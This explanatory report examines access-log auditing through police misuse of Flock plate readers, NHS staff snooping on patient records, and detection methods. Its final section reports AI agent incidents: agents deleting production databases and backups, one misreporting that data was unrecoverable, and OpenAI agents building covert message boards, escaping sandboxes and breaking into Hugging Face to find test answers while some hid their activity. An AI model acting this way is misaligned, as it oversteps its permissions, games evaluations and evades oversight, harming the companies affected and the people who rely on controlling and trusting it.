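In 2023 Lee Nygaard, police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his ex-girlfriend's car 164 times over four months, according to Barrientos's *Police Keep Using Flock Cameras to Stalk Their Exes*. He also searched for her new boyfriend's car 64 times, as *Flock-Powered Police Chiefs Stalking Women Shows Why Warrants Are Needed* reports, and he resigned.

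In Braselton, Georgia, police chief Michael Steffman looked up the plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The searches for Bakely's car continued for about 13 months, and many took place between midnight and 4 a.m. In July 2024, when she pressed him on how he knew where she had been, he texted that he had used a "Flock camera" and insisted that he had looked only once. Months later she heard about Have I Been Flocked, a website where people can check whether their plate appears in released police logs, and found hundreds of searches there.

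Bakely applied for a restraining order in August 2025, but a judge ruled that she lacked evidence of current stalking. Her complaint then reached the county sheriff, whose office asked state investigators to take the case. They arrested Steffman that November on charges including stalking and misuse of plate readers (GBI, 2025). He died before trial.

Steffman's searches would have stood out to anyone who read the log. Stop Flock's *Georgia Police Chief Arrested for Using Flock Cameras to Stalk Citizens* (2025) reports 2,707 searches in 101 days, including 411 for a single plate. But in a small police force the chief would normally be the one to act on such a pattern, and Bakely did not feel safe complaining to the force Steffman led.

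An officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly ran 2,048 searches for two cars belonging to his child's mother from January into May 2026, more than a dozen a day. She had a protection order against him, but he could still use the system. An automated auditing tool that Flock introduced in April flagged his activity, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* (2026).

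An officer can also do harm with very few searches. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. The Marshall Project (2026) reports five unauthorised searches. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted searching for her car and labelling the searches "welfare" checks. The case began when she complained to a different police department. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct.

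The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing cities over the cameras, keeps a list of such cases. According to its *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), few of them began with an internal investigation, and most came to light because a victim reported the officer, usually as part of a wider stalking complaint.

| Place | Alleged searches | Period | What brought the case to light |
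|---|---|---|---|
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | About 13 months | The chief's own text, then released logs |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | Several years | A reporter's inquiry |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | Two months | The people he tracked checked released logs |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 | About five months | Flock's auditing tool |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | 10 days | An audit |

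Punishments for misusing plate-reader data have varied widely. A California deputy who used Flock while stalking his former fiancée was sentenced to six years in prison after a jury convicted him on ten charges. A Texas lieutenant who monitored several people dozens of times was suspended for two days. In Idaho, a sheriff ran his wife's plate hundreds of times, reportedly typing "test" each time, and said he was checking the system's reliability. The state's attorney general did not prosecute, partly because misusing plate readers is not in itself a crime in Idaho.

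### Reasons that nobody checks

EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. For about 20% of the searches, police entered only a vague reason, such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query".

Other studies give very different figures, partly because they count different things. In Joplin, Missouri, the advocacy group DeFlock Joplin found that officers gave a one-word reason for 85% of searches and linked less than 3% of searches to a criminal case. Some of the one-word reasons, such as "drugs", did name a type of crime.

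Some Virginia police officers still give vague reasons for their searches, despite a state law requiring them to report specific purposes. VCIJ at WHRO (2026) analysed 200,000 searches made after the law took effect in July 2025. Officers entered reasons such as "CJ", "inv" and "T", according to Stop Flock's *Virginia Police Search Vehicle Surveillance Data 24/7. 'Why?' Isn't Always Clear*. In more than 1,800 searches, the only reason given was some version of "suspicious".

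Some officers plainly expected nobody to read the reasons they entered for their searches. Alajaji and Maass (2026) report in *The High Crime of “LMAO”* that in May 2025 an officer in Goshen searched 6,474 camera networks and gave the reason as "idk", short for "I don't know". Others entered "lol" or random letters.

Typing a reason for a search takes a few seconds, so the requirement constrains officers only if somebody might check the reason against the facts, as the FBI's lawyers and auditors do. Without that check, an honest officer has no incentive to write more than "inv", and a dishonest one can write "welfare" at no greater risk of getting caught. A vague reason is therefore weak evidence of misuse. The greater harm is that thousands of vague entries from ordinary police work make it hard for a reviewer to pick out the improper ones.

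Agencies that share their cameras are even less able to judge whether a search was justified. The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, logged more than 6,700 searches with only the word "investigation", according to Ban the Cams' *Waukesha Sheriff Flock system data raises questions* (2025). The department told Wisconsin Examiner that its deputies must document their use of Flock in their own reports. But other agencies can't see those reports, and the case-number column in the released log was blank.

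### What outsiders found in released logs

Journalists and campaigners have obtained many of these logs through public-records requests. Some police departments released them without hiding the plate numbers, which led a developer to build Have I Been Flocked, the look-up site that Bakely used (404 Media). The site now covers about 243 million searches for 4.7 million plates. People who suspect that an officer is tracking them can check it without asking the officer's department.

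Reporters also noticed patterns in released logs that led to criminal charges against a sheriff's sergeant in Indian River County, Florida, and an officer in Georgetown, Indiana.

The logs also exposed searches that departments may have considered proper. In Texas, a sheriff's official searched 83,345 cameras with the note "had an abortion, search for female". Police described it as a missing-person search, but EFF later obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of the fetus and asked prosecutors about possible charges. More than 80 agencies used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in their stated reasons for searches, often without naming a crime (EFF). UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) reports that at least eight local police agencies in Washington state appeared to have let the US Border Patrol search their cameras. An internal audit for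 violations of department rules would probably miss searches that the department allows.

Outsiders can also misread a short log entry. When EFF asked about a search in Davidson, North Carolina, labelled "Employment Background", the police chief called the label a "poor choice of words". He said the search concerned a possible violation of a protective order that had surfaced during a background check (EFF).

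Publishing the logs can harm the people in them. A plate number can identify a crime victim or alert a suspect that police are looking for them. EFF and 404 Media had logs with visible plates and chose not to publish them. Police in El Cajon, California, hid every plate and the reason for every search, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026), which leaves little for an outsider to check. Virginia's new law shields the logs from release altogether (Ban the Cams, 2025).

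Publishing the reasons officers give for their searches could also make those reasons less informative. The Texas abortion search drew attention because the official stated its purpose plainly. Officers who expect the public to read their entries may learn to write "investigation" instead.

### Menus, case numbers and automatic flags

In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence type from a menu (Colwell, in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*). Officers can no longer enter "idk", but the menu, like the FBI's old one, requires only a category and no facts about the search. Many officers choose "other", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"* (2026).

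Case numbers are a stronger check, because a reviewer can look up the case. Flock gave agencies the option to require them in July 2025, and its chief executive announced in August 2026 that they would be mandatory by the end of the year (Langley, 2026, in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Officers will be able to skip the case number in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. The rule would have made Steffman's searches harder to explain. But an officer can still enter the number of an unrelated case unless the software also confirms that the plate belongs to that case.

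The auditing tool, Audit Assistance, looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car, searches outside working hours, or searches for one plate under several case numbers. By August more than a third of Flock's customers had adopted it voluntarily, and it too becomes mandatory by the end of 2026. Flock also plans to automatically suspend users whose activity looks abnormal enough, until an administrator has reviewed it. Automatic suspension could have ended the tracking in Shively within days instead of months, but five "welfare" checks might never trigger it.

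The tool has caught people misusing the system. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in one week in August after the tool exposed personal searches. Flock says Albany, Georgia, fired five officers. Nobody has measured how many people the tool misses. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, outsiders cannot tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or far fewer. The rise in cases may also be partly due to press coverage and the public look-up site, which put pressure on departments to check their logs.

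Flock's alerts go to administrators in the officer's own department, so they are little help when the department's leaders are involved. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief allegedly used the cameras to follow his ex-wife and told other officers to track her. He and his deputy resigned. The Institute for Justice wants police to obtain a judge's warrant for each search, which would put the decision outside the department. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, replies that officers usually need plate information quickly and that warrants could delay their response to active threats. An emergency exception would address active threats, but not routine searches that are urgent without being emergencies.

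### Flock's defence of its logs

Langley has argued that the Georgia chief's case shows that the safeguards work, because investigators used Flock's logs. David Ulevitch, whose firm has invested in Flock, says the company exposed about 40 officers whom nobody would otherwise have disciplined. He calls them "an infinitesimally small number" of the country's police.

The logs make cases easier to prove. WSB-TV reports that the Georgia investigation started with a tip, and that state agents worked with Flock to gather enough evidence to charge Steffman. Without a log, Bakely would have had little more than Steffman's text messages. But as at Twitter, the log helped only after somebody knew whom to investigate, and by then it had been recording Steffman's searches for about a year. The cameras also made it easier to track Bakely, though Langley said that Steffman "was going to do this, one way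 or another". Steffman worked 15 miles from Bakely's home, so without the cameras he would have had to follow her or plant a tracker, and both take more effort and carry more risk than typing a plate number.

Even a complete log can contain the wrong name. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Flock has since made everyone confirm their identity with a second step, such as a code, when they log in.

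### Atlanta's 0.07% and Minnesota's half

In September 2026 Atlanta published an audit of 115,578 Flock searches by its police. The audit flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07%, for further review (Abusaid, 2026, in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). That sounds far better than the review of Minnesota's driver records for 2012, which found that over half of police users had made questionable searches.

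However, Atlanta counted searches, while Minnesota counted users. Minnesota's roughly 11,000 users made about 3.8 million searches through the driver-records website that year, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor. If half of them had each made one questionable search, those searches would be only 0.14% of the total. A large share of users can therefore be involved even when a very small share of searches is improper.

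Minnesota's records also show that 110 employees of 59 agencies looked up the same murder victim 158 times in a single month (Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches*). Most of them must have searched only once or twice, so an alert for repeated searches by one officer would miss the pattern. It appears only when someone counts the searches for each person looked up.

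The state had kept logs all along, but the two agencies that held them did little to monitor them and had no written policy on penalties. The auditor recommended that police chiefs check their own staff's searches, because chiefs know who was on duty and what each officer was working on. This is sensible advice for most departments, but Steffman was a chief himself and would have been responsible for reviewing his own searches.

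By April 2014, Minnesota required police to state a purpose before viewing a driver's photograph and had begun random audits. It had also introduced software to find unusual patterns of use, but the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor noted that the state and local police still had to write better rules for what the software should flag.

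## Hospital staff who open patients' records without cause

In June 2023, Valdo Calocane stabbed three people to death in Nottingham, England. More than 90 employees of the NHS trust that runs the city's hospitals opened the victims' medical records, some for a legitimate reason. The Daily Mirror revealed the breach in March 2025. The BBC then obtained details from a relative of one of the victims, according to Healthcare Management's *Over 90 hospital staff accessed Nottingham attack victims’ records*.

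Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust began investigating inappropriate access to the Nottingham attack victims' records in early 2025, at least a year and a half after the killings. The investigations covered doctors, nurses and other staff (Local Government Lawyer, *NHS trust dismisses 11 staff members over Nottingham attack victims' records*). In May 2026, the trust announced 11 dismissals and action against another 14 employees (*Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*). By October, dismissals had reached 15, according to Cedar News' *NHS data breaches a 'disgrace', says health secretary* (2026).

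Emma Webber, whose son Barnaby was one of the victims, told Sky News that the misuse was discovered because the family insisted, not through any "due diligence" (kmfm's *Eleven NHS staff sacked for accessing medical records of Nottingham attack victims*). If she is right, the trust could identify the staff from its access log once somebody asked, but nobody there had been checking the log.

Hospitals depend on such checks because they cannot restrict access as tightly as Uber or Twitter could have. A doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies may give the wrong drug, whereas a support worker who has to wait for permission annoys a customer. In *Curiosity is not an excuse*, Arnold (2026), head of the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, points out that patients can arrive in a clinician's care at a moment's notice.

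Junior doctors and medical students can also change departments as often as once a week, which makes detailed permissions hard to keep up to date (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011, *Explanation-Based Auditing*). Hospitals therefore tend to let far more people open a record than need to, and keep a log in the hope of detecting misuse afterwards.

### Breaking the glass

An emergency override lets a hospital close some records without locking out a doctor who urgently needs one. Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* gives the procedure for a record-sharing service that hospitals and patients both use:

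1. The clinician finds the patient in the organisation's list and clicks "Ask for access".
2. The clinician selects an option stating that they need emergency access for the patient's safety.
3. A message warns that this route is only for emergencies and that the system will log the event.
4. The record opens and stays open to the clinician until they next log out.
5. The patient, if registered with the service, receives an email about the access, and the organisation's privacy officer receives a report of all such accesses.

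The email lets the patient check who opened her record, and she may know things the hospital doesn't, for example that the nurse who opened it is her ex-husband's new partner. It would not have protected the Nottingham victims, because they were already dead.

Some hospitals require staff to give a reason before opening a record, but only for selected records. Texas Children's *Compliance and privacy spotlight break the glass Epic* explains that staff must document their reason before opening a marked record in Epic, the hospital's records software. The hospital often marks its own employees' records because colleagues might be curious about them. The American Medical Association's *Are "Break-the-Glass" functions required for employee EHR access?* advises against putting this barrier on every employee's record and would limit it to employees who ask for it. That spares clinicians some extra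 steps, but employees who don't expect colleagues to snoop are unlikely to ask for it.

Staff can come to use overrides routinely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital system that relied heavily on overrides and found their use "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Hospitals seldom publish override rates, so it is hard to say how typical this is today. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, a study of overrides on genetic reports, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues write that users of health records frequently get around security rules to do their daily work.

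Frequent overrides usually mean that the normal permissions don't match the work. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated a large hospital where permissions depended on an employee's role. There were too many overrides to check them all, and checking even a few percent would have been a very large job. The thesis favoured tying access to decisions about each patient's care, partly because staff would then spend less time overriding blocks on information they needed every day.

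Reviewers also learn very little from an override that staff use every day. Suppose 90% of improper accesses go through the override. An override then multiplies the odds that an access was improper by 900 if 0.1% of proper accesses go through it, but by only 1.8 if half of them do. The reasons staff give become less useful too, because someone who sees the same warning several times a shift is likely to enter whatever opens the record fastest.

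If the log shows that one ward overrides the block for the same kind of patient every day, the hospital can add those patients to the ward's normal access instead of reviewing more overrides. The remaining overrides will then be unusual enough to be worth checking.

### Looking for a recorded link to the patient

Fabbri and LeFevre proposed explanation-based auditing, a way to check every access without asking staff to type a reason. Legitimate work usually leaves a trace elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, for example, that explains why he opened her record. Software can search for such a trace and send a reviewer only the accesses for which it finds none.

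An explanation is a path through the database from the patient in a log entry to the employee in the same entry. The simplest path passes through one table, such as a list of appointments that names both of them. A longer path might run from a patient, Bob, to his appointment with Dr Mike, then to the paediatrics department where Dr Mike works, and then to Dr Dave, who works there too. Alice's appointment with somebody else does not explain why Dr Dave opened her record, because no path leads from that appointment to him.

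A template is a kind of path that can explain many accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre's software found templates by searching for paths that explained at least 1% of the accesses it examined and used no more than three tables. An administrator could then reject any that made no sense.

The researchers tested the method on one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System. The logs recorded about 4.5 million accesses by about 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They also had data on appointments, visits, documents, laboratory tests, medications and X-rays.

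Many staff had no direct link to the patient, because appointments usually name the doctor but not the nurse working with them. The software therefore inferred working groups from the log. It linked employees who had opened the same patients' records, and gave a link more weight if few other people had opened those records. One of the 33 largest groups clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included the medical students who were training there that week.

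| Accesses tested | Links that counted as an explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointment, visit or document involving the employee, or an earlier access by the same employee | 90% |
| All, on the seventh day | The same, plus links through the employee's working group | Over 94% |
| First accesses only | Appointment, visit or document involving the employee | 11% |
| First accesses, on the seventh day | Any direct link, including tests, medications and X-rays | 34% |
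| First accesses, on the seventh day | The same, plus longer paths through working groups | 73% |

The 94% figure overstates how well the method works. Most log entries were repeat accesses, and the software treated an employee's earlier access to a record as an explanation for opening it again. Under that rule, a nurse who looks up her neighbour on Monday has an explanation for doing so again on Tuesday. First accesses are the ones that need explaining, and the method explained at most 73% of them.

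Because Fabbri and LeFevre had no set of confirmed snooping cases to test against, they paired employees and patients at random to create as many fake accesses as real ones, then counted how many of the fakes the software explained. Direct links such as appointments explained very few. Working groups explained more, and in one test that used all the available data, about a third of the explained accesses were fake.

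Real snooping is probably harder to detect than these random pairs. A random employee seldom has any connection with a random patient, but a nurse may snoop on the record of a neighbour who is being treated on her ward. The software would find that connection and classify her access as legitimate.

It would also flag some honest staff for review. Nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital were among the staff whose accesses most often lacked an explanation, because the data did not record which patients they had helped. Better data would reduce these false alarms. Adding data on tests, medications and X-rays had already raised the share of first accesses with a direct link from 13% to 34%.

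Statistical anomaly detection looks instead for unusual behaviour. Fabbri and LeFevre describe an earlier system that compared each employee with others who opened similar records. It could expose a habitual snooper but could miss a normally well-behaved nurse who opens one celebrity's record, because that barely changes her overall pattern.

Other detectors assess each access separately. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2014 method adapted from film and product recommendation software. The method used the behaviour of similar employees to predict which patients an employee was likely to deal with, and flagged unlikely employee-patient pairs. However, it relied on past data from a single site and ignored the time of day and where the employee worked.

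A reviewer can check an explanation against the appointment book, whereas an anomaly score gives little idea of why an access looked odd. But anomaly detection can work where appointments are poorly recorded, and it might flag a doctor who has a genuine link to a patient but reads far more of the record than colleagues do. A hospital could use both, with reviewers starting with the unexplained accesses that have the highest anomaly scores.

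### How many alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose staff open records 1,000,000 times and 100 of these accesses are improper. A detector that catches 95% of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 proper ones produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Reviewers have 10,094 alerts to check, of which fewer than 1% are real. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 840 hours.

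The calculation needs three quantities. Let *p* be the share of all accesses that are improper, *s* the share of improper accesses that the detector catches, and *f* the share of proper accesses that it wrongly flags. Then:

Share of alerts that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For *N* accesses, the number of alerts is *N* × (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Multiplying this by the time per alert gives the total review time.

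Because *p* is so small, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate. A perfect catch rate would add only five real alerts to the 95, and still fewer than 1% of alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

| Proper accesses wrongly flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
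| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 8.7% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% | 16 hours |

At Michigan's 4.5 million log entries a week, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 45,000 false alerts. Reviewing them would take 3,750 hours a week, or 100 full-time staff. Much of this work would be duplicated, because one visit to a record can create several entries. The entries involved only about 500,000 different pairs of employee and patient. If reviewers looked at each pair once and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of pairs, they would need about 420 hours a week, or 11 full-time staff.

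Explanation-based auditing has the same problem. If it explains 94% of a million accesses, it leaves 60,000 for a reviewer, about six times as many as with the detector in the example. It removes most of the harmless accesses, but the hospital still has to narrow down those that remain, perhaps by starting with employees who share a surname or address with the patient.

Hospitals can also make alerts more reliable by looking where misuse is more common. In Nottingham, the trust has acted against at least 25 of the roughly 90 employees who opened the victims' records, more than a quarter. If a quarter of the accesses to a record are improper, about 97% of the same detector's alerts will identify real misuse. This is a good reason to check every access to the record of a patient in the news, though such checks, like the US State Department's list of 38 names, leave other people unprotected.

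Many hospitals lack the staff to investigate even a modest number of alerts. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the confidentiality of health data in England, consulted the people who handle such cases. The resulting report, *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), says that organisations with monitoring software do not always have the capacity to investigate what it flags. Uber's alerts had gone unread for the same reason. Some incidents come to light only when a patient complains or a colleague notices, so the scale of inappropriate access is unknown.

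### A warning email on the same night

A trial at a large US academic medical centre suggests that a quick response can take little effort. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) followed 444 employees whom a monitoring system had caught opening records without permission between January and July 2018. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and did not contact the other 225. The email said that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation.

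Four of the employees who received the warning email (2%) opened records without cause again before the end of July, compared with 90 of those who did not receive it (40%). The email reduced the share of repeat offenders by about 95%.

The unwarned employees committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as before. Employees were evidently going back to check on particular people. Michigan's rule that an earlier access explains a later one would have cleared nearly all of these repeats. A monthly audit would have been too late to stop many of the violations, since 88 of the 326 came within ten days of the first offence.

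The centre disciplined everyone it had caught, but only after the trial was over. The email therefore worked before anybody had been punished, though the employees who received it probably expected punishment if they carried on. The trial cannot show whether a warning would work in a hospital that never disciplined anyone.

The hospital's email seems likely to have worked partly because it referred to something the recipient had just done, which showed that a person or a program had noticed. Uber's pop-up warning, which few employees reportedly took seriously, did not do this. No trial has compared the two directly.

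The study has several weaknesses:

- It covers one hospital over seven months, and someone caught in July had only a few weeks in which to reoffend.
- It describes itself as nonrandomised but also says that the centre selected recipients at random, without explaining how.
- Its methods section refers to a statistical test on hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which have nothing to do with the trial. The text seems to come from another study.
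- Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records.
- It counts only the violations that the system detected. An employee who responded to the email by asking a colleague to look would appear to have stopped.

None of these is likely to explain the whole gap between 2% and 40%, but the effect elsewhere could be much smaller. The trial also measured only repeat offences. An email sent after the first offence cannot prevent it, although staff who hear that colleagues have received one may be deterred.

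False alarms make the method harder to copy. The centre later confirmed that all the accesses in the trial were violations, but in the example with a million accesses, automatic emails would accuse honest staff 9,999 times, and staff might soon learn to ignore the emails. Asking employees by email why they had opened the record would offend fewer people, and their answers would help reviewers decide which cases to pursue.

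### Suspensions and prosecutions in the UK

The NHS has recently turned to tougher penalties. In July 2026 it warned staff that it would report improper access to the ICO and the police, and that offenders could lose their jobs and professional accreditation or go to prison (SC Media, *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access*, 2026). By September, staff suspected of snooping faced immediate suspension (Manga, *NHS Staff who Snoop on Patient Records face Immediate Suspension*, 2026).

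Several of the cases behind this crackdown resemble the one in Nottingham. After three girls were murdered at a dance workshop in Southport in July 2024, an audit found that 48 staff had opened victims' records without good reason (Bunn, *Southport survivor 'devastated' after NHS workers accessed victims' hospital records without reason*, 2026). About 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened a seriously injured child's records without proper justification, SC Media reports. In September 2026, a trust in the east of England suspended ten employees or removed them from duty over access to the records of Noah Woods, a three-year-old who had died (The News International, *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records*, 2026).

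Counting how many employees have opened each patient's record could show when many of them are looking out of curiosity, as with the Minnesota murder victim. Alerts about individual employees miss this pattern.

Misuse can also continue, or first come to light, long after the public has lost interest. A hospital trust in Bristol is investigating staff who may have opened the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager, since his death in 2016. Dean (2026) reports in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager’s records* that his parents have learned that at least five staff may have done so. One of them, a doctor who has since left the trust, reported themselves to the medical regulator.

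Prosecution remains rare. The ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) counts more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations between January and mid-October 2026, excluding those not yet assessed. Over the past decade, the ICO has prosecuted 16 healthcare workers. Muncaster's *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident* (2026) reports that even a worker who tried to sell the princess's medical records received a caution rather than a prosecution.

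An employee would therefore have more reason to fear dismissal than prison. Hospitals can also respond unevenly to the misuse they detect. The National Data Guardian heard that data protection and personnel teams often have different priorities when they handle a breach.

Arnold regards snooping as mainly a problem of culture. He recommends that senior leaders remind all staff of their duties as soon as a serious local incident occurs, and says he has seen such messages work as "a genuinely effective deterrent". He gives no figures, but the idea is plausible and takes very little effort. Unlike the email in the US trial, a reminder could reach staff before anyone has opened the record.

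On 12 November 2026, Arnold wrote to more than 200 health leaders asking for their personal assurance that their controls work, including monitoring that can spot suspicious access. Leaders who had not reviewed these controls in the previous six months have three months to do so. Such assurances can be misleading, as Uber's statement to New York about its audits showed. The ICO would learn more by also asking each hospital how many alerts it received last month and how long it took to investigate them.

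## AI agents that exceeded their task inside company systems

In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted databases, gave bad advice or broke into other companies' systems, mostly while trying to finish a job that somebody had given them. Hospital staff who open a neighbour's record, by contrast, usually want to know something about that person. Few of the agent incidents involved a search for someone's records, but they show what agents have done with more access than a task required, or under rules that no software enforced.

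### Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. The project was under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data.

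Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had been working in development, the version of an application meant for building and testing. It could still delete live data, so the freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Replit apparently learned of the deletion when Lemkin posted about it online. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database; he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). When he asked why it had deleted everything, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100, Tom's Hardware reports. Confessions at the NSA gave investigators facts that only the analyst knew, but an agent's confession is much weaker evidence because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not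 it is true.

Replit then separated development databases from production ones, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation matters most, because it protects production data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

A similar deletion on 24 April 2026 took nine seconds. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent used an access token (a password for programs) that gave it full permissions at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. With a single request, it deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

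The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, blames Cursor and Railway as well as the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* quotes him on "systemic failures" that went beyond one mistaken command. He has a point about the token, because a task in the staging environment did not require permission to delete live data or the backups needed to restore it. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have read an alert in time to stop it.

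### An outage at Amazon and bad advice at Meta

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down after engineers used the company's coding agent, Kiro. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported it two months later. According to TechTarget, an unnamed source told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's sources also described at least one other outage that involved Amazon's AI tools.

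Amazon disputed much of this. It said there had been only one interruption, to the Cost Explorer service in one of its 39 regions, and blamed "user error" by someone who had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions). Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users change that setting.

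These accounts are compatible. Someone gave the role too many permissions, and the agent, if the newspaper's source is right, chose a drastic way to use them. An engineer with the same role could have made the same choice, but Amazon's explanation does not cover why the agent chose deletion. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS made review by a colleague mandatory only afterwards. That change suggests AWS saw a wider problem than one badly configured role.

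Amazon was also pushing its staff to use the tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says managers had set a target of 80% weekly use and were tracking progress closely. An engineer under that pressure has a reason to turn off the authorisation prompts.

At Meta, an AI agent contributed to a data exposure without opening the data itself. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer without the colleague's permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on a report by The Information. When an employee followed the advice, large amounts of company and user data became visible for more than two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed that an incident occurred and gave it the second-highest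 rating on its internal scale.

Restricting which records the agent could open would not have helped, because a person made the change that exposed the data. Requiring the colleague to approve the post might have helped, but only if the colleague had spotted the mistake, which the employee who relied on the answer missed.

### OpenAI's agents and their message board

The most serious incident began on 8 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it could not open them because it was working in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent then tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that OpenAI let agents use.

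That attempt failed, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it describe other agents that went further. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board, although they were supposed to be working separately. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials, which allowed them to write files. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

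OpenAI missed several chances to stop them:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handled the incident did not know how significant this was.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator powers over Artifactory the day before.
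- On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash. OpenAI revoked their credentials, stopped giving new tasks the shared one and blocked the known weaknesses. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents built a second message board by hiding messages in folder names. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. After finding a new way onto the internet, the agents looked for solutions on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets.

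Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, using passwords that its users had accidentally made public and previously unreported flaws. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some of the company's own credentials. Most already had the right answers to their tasks, but they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

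Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials in its own network on 19 July. The company connected the two events the next day, nine days after the Hugging Face intrusion began and more than seven weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents reach the internet. Some agents had also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

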